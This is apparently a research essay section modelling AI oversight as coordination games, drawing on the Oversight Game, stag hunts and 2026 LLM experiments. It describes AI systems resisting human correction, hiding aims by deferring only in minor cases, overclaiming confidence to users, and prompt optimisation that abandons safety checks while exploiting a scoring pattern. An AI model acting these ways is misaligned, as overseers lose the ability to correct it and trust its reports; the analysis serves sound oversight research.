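In the gridworld, the rate of safety violations fell from about 15 percent to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training rounds. In all ten training runs on the tool-use tasks, the final rates of asking and overseeing in risky states were each at least about 98 percent.

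Overman and Bayati calculate that, in the smart-lock task, never asking yields −32 on average and always asking yields about −18. They give about +21 for asking only at the two risky points. That seems too high, because each supervised step carries a total penalty of 6 and there is a 30 percent chance that the first check ends the task early. Accounting for both gives between 10 and 13, which is still far better than never asking or always asking.

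In a repeat of the gridworld experiment, asking reduced only the AI's reward, by 0.05, and overseeing reduced only the human's, by 0.5. Violations still reduced both. The AI ended up asking in about 40 percent of steps and the human overseeing in about 32 percent, again with no violations.

A weaker form of the theorem covers such small differences in reward, but its bound is too loose to explain this success. The human's value can still fall by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the largest private difference in reward per step and γ measures how much future rewards count. With κ = 0.5 and the gridworld's γ of 0.99, this limit is 200, four times the penalty for entering the lava.

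### A risky state as a minimum-effort game

Overman and Bayati do not connect their game to the minimum-effort game. The connection in this part is an inference from their reward formula, and it concerns one decision at a time. Suppose the proposed action will cause an expected damage of D, meaning the probability of harm times its size, and that a correction prevents it. Count asking and overseeing as an effort of 1, and playing and trusting as an effort of 0. The reward is then:

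shared reward = D × (lowest effort) − (asking cost × AI's effort) − (overseeing cost × human's effort) − D

This is a minimum-effort game with two players and two effort levels. Each player also bears the other's cost, which is unusual, but neither can change that cost, so it does not affect their best replies. With the gridworld's numbers, the shared rewards are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
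|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −50.0 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Ask–oversee and play–trust are both strict equilibria. In ask–oversee, an AI that stops asking or a human who stops overseeing saves 0.1 but causes damage of 50. In play–trust, either player would lose 0.1 by changing alone. Both equilibria exist whenever the payoff lost by asking and the payoff lost by overseeing are each above zero and below the expected damage. In a safe state there is no damage to prevent, so play–trust is the only equilibrium.

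In a risky state, asking raises the expected reward if

chance that the human oversees > cost of asking / D

This is the earlier threshold b/a, where b is the penalty for asking and a is the damage. In the gridworld it is 0.1/50, or 0.002. The human should likewise oversee if the AI has more than a 0.2 percent chance of asking. At the start of training, each side took part about half the time, which is 250 times the threshold and may help explain why training reached the good equilibrium. A random safe move sometimes leads back towards the lava, so one correction may prevent less than the full damage. Even if a correction prevented only a tenth of the damage, the threshold would be 2 percent.

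The tool-use tasks had higher thresholds. Their expected damage ranged from about 13 to 48, so a cost of 3 gives thresholds between 6 and 24 percent, ignoring changes in the task's final reward. The language models began far above these thresholds, partly because they had instructions to ask or oversee when an action was risky or unclear. A human policy that began by checking 5 percent of risky steps would have been below the threshold in every tool-use task.

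### When supervision becomes expensive

The next table keeps the damage at 50 and raises both costs together. It also compares the shared reward with a version in which each side bears only the cost of its own effort. Play–trust is worth −50 in every row.

| Cost of asking and of overseeing | Chance of the other's effort needed | Ask–oversee, shared costs | Ask–oversee, each pays its own |
|---|---|---|---|
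| 0.1 | 0.2% | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 20% | −20 | −10 |
| 24 | 48% | −48 | −24 |
| 30 | 60% | −60 | −30 |
| 45 | 90% | −90 | −45 |

If both sides start at 50 percent and move towards whatever pays better, they reach ask–oversee in the first three rows and play–trust in the last two. With shared costs, play–trust is always better for the team, because two efforts of 30 add up to more than the damage they prevent. With separate costs, both sides would prefer ask–oversee in every row but would still move to play–trust in the last two, which would be a coordination failure in the ordinary sense.

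The shared reward therefore makes coordination easier, because the better equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one when both players count both costs. If each player counts only its own cost, the risk-dominant equilibrium can be the worse one, as it is in many stag hunts. A company that supervises an AI system probably counts its own staff time more carefully than any cost on the AI's side. The gridworld test with separate costs came closer to this situation, but its costs were so small that the thresholds were still only 0.1 and 1 percent.

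### What the guarantees leave open

In a game with a potential, players who learn independently will end up close to some equilibrium. Overman and Bayati rely on this result, but play–trust is also an equilibrium, so the players could end up near it. A second theorem shows that the least burdensome safe pair of policies is stable as long as the players consider only safe alternatives. A third shows that if the penalty is large enough, every best pair of policies is safe. Neither theorem shows that players who learn independently will find such a pair.

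A larger penalty lowers the threshold but does not remove the bad equilibrium, because an AI that asks a human who is not checking spends effort and gains nothing, however great the damage.

The alignment theorem even allows a move towards the bad equilibrium. Suppose the human has stopped overseeing in the gridworld. If the AI then stops asking, the shared reward rises from −50.1 to −50.0, so both players gain, as the theorem requires. But together they could earn −0.2. The theorem's comparison holds the human's policy fixed, and reaching the better equilibrium requires both policies to change.

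One danger Overman and Bayati want to address is passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on a system more than they should. An overseer who has seen hundreds of harmless steps may check very rarely by the time a risky one arrives. None of their experiments started with an overseer who rarely checks, so the results do not show whether training could change that.

Two changes to the rules would help. If asking carried no penalty, as effort carried none in some of the 1990 rounds, the AI could never lose by asking. If the human saw the request before deciding whether to check, and knew that the state was risky, the human would do better to check whenever the expected damage outweighed the burden of checking. An AI that anticipated this would ask. The second change requires a human who is available whenever a request arrives, which the Oversight Game rules out by having both players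 choose at the same time.

### A second illustration: resistance and restriction

Under play–trust, the AI acts alone and the human does not check it. People concerned about relations between humans and AI systems often worry about the opposite problem, in which humans impose tight controls because they expect the AI to evade them, and the AI evades them because they are tight. The Oversight Game cannot represent this problem because the human in it has no way to restrict an AI that plays.

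The following game can have two equilibria. Its payoffs are invented for illustration, and the game does not come from any of the papers discussed here. The AI either defers to human correction or resists it, and the human either grants the AI latitude or restricts it. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Human grants latitude | Human restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI defers** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
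| **AI resists** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two strict equilibria. In the first, the AI defers and the human grants it latitude. In the second, the AI resists and the human restricts it. Both sides prefer the first. If p is the chance that the human grants latitude, deferring gives the AI an average payoff of 4p, and resisting gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), so deferring is better only if p is above two thirds. Likewise, granting latitude is better for the human only if the chance that the AI defers is above two thirds.

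This is a stag hunt in which the bad equilibrium is risk-dominant. A player who unilaterally deviates loses 1 from the good equilibrium and 2 from the bad one. If each side thinks the other has a 50% chance of cooperating, they will therefore choose resistance and restriction. In the gridworld, a one-in-500 chance was enough to justify asking.

Early experience could also matter more in this game. If the first AI systems resist and humans respond with restrictions, a later system that would defer to a tolerant human still does better by resisting. Each side's behaviour then confirms the other's expectations, although both would prefer the equilibrium in which the AI defers and humans are tolerant.

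### When the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma

These results depend on the payoff of 3 for a player who fails to cooperate while the other side cooperates. If it rises to 3.5, the threshold goes up from 67 to 80 percent, and at 3.9 it is about 95 percent. Above 4, resisting is better for the AI whatever the human does, and restricting is better for the human whatever the AI does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and resist–restrict is the only equilibrium if the two sides meet once. The good equilibrium disappears even if only one side gains by failing to cooperate. For example, if only the AI gains by resisting a tolerant human, it will resist, and the human's best reply is still to restrict it.

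Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that, under current law, humans and AI systems will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. In their formal models, each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose giving AI systems some of the basic private-law rights that corporations already have, such as making contracts and holding property. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier version of the article, described this as a way to transform the game's equilibrium.

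If they are right about the present, better expectations alone would not help, because a player in a one-time prisoner's dilemma does better by attacking even if the other side is certain to cooperate. The payoffs would have to change first, but that might only turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the temptation payoff in the illustration is 5, and new rights raise the payoff from mutual cooperation from 4 to 6. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but conflict remains one, and each side still has to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate. A legal reform of this kind might therefore have to change expectations as well as payoffs, for example by taking effect for both sides at a publicly known time.

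### Which of the 2026 models have several equilibria

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information to the Oversight Game. The AI knows whether its proposed action is harmful, and the human knows how much she values each outcome. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The shelf has a 30 percent chance of being damaged, and only the robot can detect the damage. For an operator who cares about the damage, the grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Asking subtracts 100 from the payoff, and overseeing subtracts nothing.

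If the operator treats a request as uninformative, she expects the grasp to be worth 49 on average and lets it go ahead. The robot then only loses value by asking, so it has no reason to ask even when it knows that the stack will probably fall. If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, she stops the grasp whenever it asks. The robot doesn't know whether this operator cares about the damage, but if there is a 50 percent chance that she does, this arrangement is worth 96 more on average than never asking.

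Tong calls these a short-sighted rule and a team optimum. Under the payoffs, both outcomes are also equilibria of the one-shot game. The bad one is not strict, because if the robot never asks, the operator's willingness to oversee affects neither the outcome nor her payoff. It is also fragile, because she would do better to stop the grasp if she believed that a request was even 20 percent more likely with a damaged shelf than with a sound one.

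In this example, the failure would not last long either. Whatever happens when the robot grasps once from a damaged shelf, the operator's estimate of the danger rises above the 34 percent at which she prefers to oversee. She would therefore correct her mistake instead of getting stuck in it, although an accident would be likely first. Tong also shows that the robot can ask in order to warn her for later rounds, and that if she is likely enough to care, this is better than never asking.

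In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent that reports its confidence before a user decides whether to delegate a task or do it herself. Some agents are honest and others only want the fee. In the last round, depending on the agent's reputation, the user may always delegate, delegate only after a confident report, or never delegate. Whenever always delegating is an equilibrium, so is delegating only after a confident report.

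The model therefore has several equilibria, and Arghal and colleagues narrow them down by assuming that the players never settle on a last-round equilibrium if another would be better for both. This is a mild form of payoff dominance, which the large groups in the 1990 minimum-effort experiments failed to achieve. In the model, the user learns about the agent's performance only by delegating to it, so a user who stops delegating no longer sees results that might restore her trust.

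Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round of the two-round game. When a language model took the agent's role, it claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Better coordination would not solve this problem, because the agent's interests differ from the user's.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes how users settle into habits of checking or accepting what an AI system produces. A user's next strategy depends on trust, the errors noticed, the effort of checking and past interactions. Some users end up checking whatever is important, while others, who care mainly about output, get locked into accepting nearly everything. The model has several stable outcomes and explicit path dependence, but Hila gives the rule for changing strategies only in general form and does not estimate it from data. Hila also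 models the collective result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which habits that suit each user lower shared standards of knowledge. Persuading users that others will check more carefully would not be enough to solve such a dilemma.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) includes an ordinary stag hunt between simulated humans and AI agents, with two pure equilibria and a third in which both sides choose at random. Most pairings learned to hunt the stag, but pairs of AI agents settled on the safe choice in every version of the one-off game.

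## What the experiments imply for people overseeing trained AI systems

A risky step in the Oversight Game can have the payoffs of a two-player minimum-effort game, but an AI system and its overseer may not play it the way students do. Researchers have also tested artificial players in coordination games, which provides some evidence about how AI systems play. There is much less evidence about how AI systems and human overseers play together. Overman and Bayati simulated the human in their experiments, and the other experiments with artificial players had no human overseers.

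### Programs that learn from rewards

Artificial learners can fail to coordinate even when they receive the same reward. In 1998 Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed that two programs that learn by trial and error, each ignoring the other's choices, can settle on a safe but inferior pair of actions. Early on, both programs try actions at random, so an action that brings a high reward only if the partner matches it brings little. Each program may then stop choosing that action before the partner has learned to match it.

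In 2017 Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer found that programs reached the better equilibrium of a stag hunt more often if they also valued their partner's reward. Crawford's stag hunt, in which a stag is worth 2 to each hunter and a rabbit is worth 1, shows why. A selfish hunter should choose the stag only if the partner is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. For a hunter who values both players' payoffs equally, the threshold falls to 25 percent, because that hunter also counts what the partner loses by hunting the stag alone.

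Risk aversion also affects which equilibrium learners reach. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt the stag and earned about 60, while more risk-averse pairs settled on the safe choice and earned about 20. When the partner's behaviour became noisy, the stag hunters lost much of their return, but the cautious learners kept most of theirs. In the repeated stag hunt of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, pairs of AI agents drifted towards choosing each action half the time. Learning from rewards evidently does not consistently lead to one equilibrium.

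### Language models

Language models have done better than people in the minimum-effort game. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included the game in a broad set of tests of older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2, which consistently chose efforts that led to efficient outcomes.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Ten copies of a model played five rounds, each choosing an effort from 0 to 10. Players earned 2 points for each unit of the group's lowest effort and lost 1 point for each unit of their own effort, the same ratio as in the 1990 experiments. Choosing 10 had a higher expected payoff than choosing 0 only if a player was about 93 percent sure that each of the other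 nine would also choose 10. Average effort was still within 20 percent of the maximum in 64 percent of cases.

The comparison with people somewhat favours the models. The main prompt stated that the best outcome for everyone was for all players to choose 10. A prompt without this statement gave similar results across six games, but it still described the challenge as coordinating on high effort. Kumar and colleagues also measured average effort instead of the minimum. If nine players choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, yet the nine lose 10 points each. Some small models that chose almost 10 here also took almost the maximum from a shared resource in another game, where restraint was better for the group, so they may simply have favoured extreme numbers.

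Two other experiments used stag hunts. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) had four different models play together, and the hunt succeeded only if all four took part. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) had up to five copies of the same model take turns, and reversed some of their choices.

| Game | Players | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | ten copies of one model | 5 | average effort near the maximum in 64% of cases |
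| Stag hunt, all four needed, one-word messages first | four different models | 5 | all hunted the stag in 77% of rounds |
| Stag hunt, three of five needed, one player's choices reversed | five copies of one model | up to 4 | enough players hunted the stag in 97% of rounds |

Messages seem to matter a lot in the four-player game. El Mir and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one word from each player raised cooperation from zero to 96.7 percent. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same payoffs, with a prompt that instructs each model to maximise its own score and choose a word that will help it coordinate.

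Language models can also develop conventions. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of models play a naming game in pairs. The groups settled on a shared name without central direction, sometimes with a collective bias that the individual models did not have. A committed minority could move a group to another name. No name was better than another, so the experiment does not show how often groups of models settle on a bad convention.

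Copies of one AI model that read the same history probably disagree less than people do, and disagreement causes the downward drift in Crawford's model. This might be why Kumar and colleagues found no credible effect of group size between six and 20 players, although they did not test this explanation and their estimate pools six different games.

### One pair or a large group

One person supervising one AI system resembles the fixed pairs in the 1990 experiments, which mostly succeeded in coordinating. But if the developer keeps replacing the model, or a different employee answers each request, the arrangement is closer to the pairs with changing partners, whose choices showed no clear trend.

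Many AI instances resemble the large group only if one lapse can spoil the work of all the others. Suppose a company runs 100 instances with access to the same secret, and each asks for approval 99 percent of the time before taking a step that could reveal it. If their lapses are independent, all 100 ask in only 37 percent of cases. If they are copies that always make the same choice, all 100 ask in 99 percent of cases and none asks in the other 1 percent.

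When instances work on separate tasks, a lapse damages only one task, and the other instances' requests keep their value. Each instance plays a separate game with its overseer, so adding instances does not make coordination harder in any one game.

Adding overseers can make a safeguard more or less reliable. If three reviewers each check a request 80 percent of the time and all three must check it to prevent harm, the safeguard works 51 percent of the time. If any one of them can stop the action, it works 99 percent of the time. The second arrangement is Hirshleifer's best-shot case, where the largest contribution counts, but each reviewer may leave the work to the others.

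### The cost of asking

In the human experiments, raising the cost of effort relative to its benefit reliably lowered effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested how cost affects something close to a safety check. Each of two agents could either answer its own question, worth 0.35, or pay 0.10 to find out which option was unsafe for its partner and post a warning. Each agent earned 0.55 if both checked and used the warnings, and 0.35 if neither checked.

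An agent that checks gains 0.05 if its partner also checks and loses 0.45 otherwise, so it should check only if the partner is more than 90 percent likely to do so. If checking costs more than 0.15, an agent does better not to check, even when its partner is certain to. Between 0.15 and 0.30, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both agents would still be better off if both checked.

| Model | Checked at low cost | Checked at a cost of 0.40 |
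|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% (cost 0.15) | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% (no cost) | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 77% (no cost) | 3% |
| Fable 5 | 56% (no cost) | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 49% (no cost) | 24% |

All five models checked less as the cost of checking rose, but the drop did not come at the cost where a selfish player would stop. GPT-5.6 Sol still checked in 70 percent of episodes at a cost of 0.30. In a separate test, Malenfant gave each model a scripted partner that always did its part. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46 percent of the decisions where checking lowered its own payoff, and Fable 5 in 98 percent, although both had identified the payoffs correctly.

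Making it easy to ask has the most experimental support of the recommendations, because the effect has the same direction in people and in these models. The exact threshold for a particular AI system is harder to predict. Fable 5 almost always checked with the scripted partner but often didn't in free play, even when checking was free.

### What each side can see

In the 1990 experiments with pairs, a player who chose 7 and heard that the minimum was 3 knew that the partner had chosen 3. Outcomes in the Oversight Game reveal less. The AI's proposed action goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human checks, so an AI that acts without asking cannot tell from the result whether the human was checking, and a human who does not check cannot tell whether the AI asked.

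A log of requests and checks would fill this gap. Showing everyone's past choices made little difference in large groups of people. A log might help more in a pair, where each member has only one other to worry about, but this is a conjecture.

The log would also have to be accurate. Liu and colleagues found that the models' choices followed the public record more closely than the true history. When the program reversed the choices of four players out of five, the hunt succeeded in only 12 percent of rounds, while the original choices would have been enough in 78 percent. Most of that gap came directly from the reversals, which turned even five votes for the stag into one. But the models also chose the stag less often as the record got worse.

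Models can react to being told that they lack information, as well as to the lack itself. El Mir and colleagues arranged four players in a ring, where each saw messages only from its two neighbours. All four hunted the stag in 5 percent of rounds when the prompt explained this restriction and in 100 percent when it did not. The second prompt also left out the number of players, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the explanation. Still, an AI system may behave differently if it is told that its overseer sees only part of its work.

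### Early incidents and early successes

One bad experience can change a model's choices within a single game. El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four players with a defector that always said it would hunt the stag and then hunted rabbits. The other players chose the stag 98 percent of the time in the first round and 43 percent in the second. Under these payoffs, a player needed to be about 67 percent sure that each of the other three would hunt the stag to justify hunting it too.

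Mixtral and DeepSeek permanently abandoned the stag in all 32 trials where they were not the defector, while Qwen and Llama did so in only five of 28. GPT-4o permanently abandoned it in all 27 of its trials in groups of four, but in only ten of 27 in groups of five or six. A developer therefore cannot measure a model's response to an incident once and treat it as fixed.

Each of these trials began with an empty history, so the models carried nothing from one game to the next. Many AI systems also start each task with no memory of earlier ones, but their overseers remember them. Path dependence in oversight could therefore come mostly from the people, because an early incident might have a lasting effect on their behaviour but not on the AI's, unless the developer adds memory or uses the incident in training.

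Early successes may be just as fragile. Participants in Ye and colleagues' experiment soon lost the benefit of rising stakes when they got new partners. A new version of a model is arguably a new partner, even if it has the same name. How much confidence an overseer should carry over depends on how similarly the two versions behave, which we cannot learn from the human experiments.

### Changing course

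Human groups stuck at effort 1 seldom moved up together. A developer can move every instance of a model at once by retraining it or changing its instructions. If the company tells its overseers about the change at the same time, both sides have a reason to revise their expectations together. This resembles the pay increases that helped Brandts and Cooper's groups recover, but no one has tested it in an experiment with overseers and AI systems.

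Being able to try again helps less when mistakes are permanent. A student in a fixed pair could soon earn back the money lost while waiting for their partner to raise their effort. An overseer can't wait like that while an AI system deletes records or publishes private data. This is a reason to check heavily at first and reduce the checks later, even if some checks waste time, because a missing check may lead to damage that nobody can undo.

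### Trained policies are not adaptive players

Most theories about the human experiments assume that players adjust after each round, but some language models hardly do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play ten rounds of a public goods game. People usually contribute about half their money at first in this game and less later. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size, and did not drop in an announced final round.

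A public goods game has different incentives from a coordination game, and Teo's working draft covers one family of older models. But if players did not adjust, Crawford's β would be zero and his formula would predict no drift. A group of models that did not adjust would stay roughly where it started, whether that was good or bad. Other models do adjust, as they reacted sharply to El Mir and colleagues' defector, so an overseer would have to test the particular system.

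Developers also change AI behaviour between games by training models and choosing which ones to keep. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models contributed to a shared target and risked losing their savings if the group missed it. At a 90 percent risk of loss, groups reached the target in 76 percent of games when the researchers chose the models at random, and in 47 percent when they favoured models that had earned more. Selection within a single group favoured the model that contributed least, because it did better than the others even though the group did worse. In populations of at least seven or eight, with a moderate or high risk, selection instead favoured a model that did well when playing with copies of itself.

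The deserter in Crawford's 1991 stag hunt had the same advantage. By analogy, a developer who keeps the versions of a system that finish the most tasks with the fewest interruptions may unintentionally select against versions that ask questions.

Training can also produce good results without any supervision. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve Muse Spark 1.1's prompt, judging it only by the final score. Team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, while checking fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. In these tasks the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new prompt relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A second method, which rewarded each check by how much it contributed to the result, produced agents that kept checking whether the pattern was present, removed or reversed. This suggests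 that developers should measure whether a system checks at the right moments, as well as whether its tasks end safely.

### Hidden aims and misplaced trust

The players in a minimum-effort game are unsure only about each other's choices, but an overseer may also be unsure what the AI system is trying to do. A system whose aims differ from the human's might gain by acting alone even when the human is certain to respond well to a request.

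Hidden aims also make a good record weaker evidence of trustworthiness. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, success at one stake was good evidence about the next, but an AI system with hidden aims might defer in every minor case and act alone only when the stakes are high. If a trustworthy system would also defer in every minor case, 100 successful tests on minor cases cannot distinguish the two.

People can trust an AI system too much even when it has no hidden aims. Hila expects users to keep accepting a system's output as long as enough of it meets their standards. A system that causes serious harm in one of every 500 tasks has an 82 percent chance of completing its first 100 without an incident, and its overseer may then conclude that checking is unnecessary. Overman and Bayati mention that the same failure can also occur when a system's decisions become too numerous or too complex for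 people to check reliably.

Mutual trust is therefore not always the good equilibrium, since in a risky state of the Oversight Game, the human's choice to "trust" is part of the bad one. Persistent trust can lower a player's payoff. In El Mir and colleagues' experiment, the models that mostly kept hunting the stag alongside the defector earned 0.45 points per round, while those that gave up earned 2.42.

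An overseer can limit this danger by checking some actions whether or not the AI asks. The Oversight Game excludes such checks, but many real systems allow people to inspect at least some actions afterwards. If an overseer inspected a random tenth of a system's actions and could recognise the unsafe ones, they would have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 unsafe actions.
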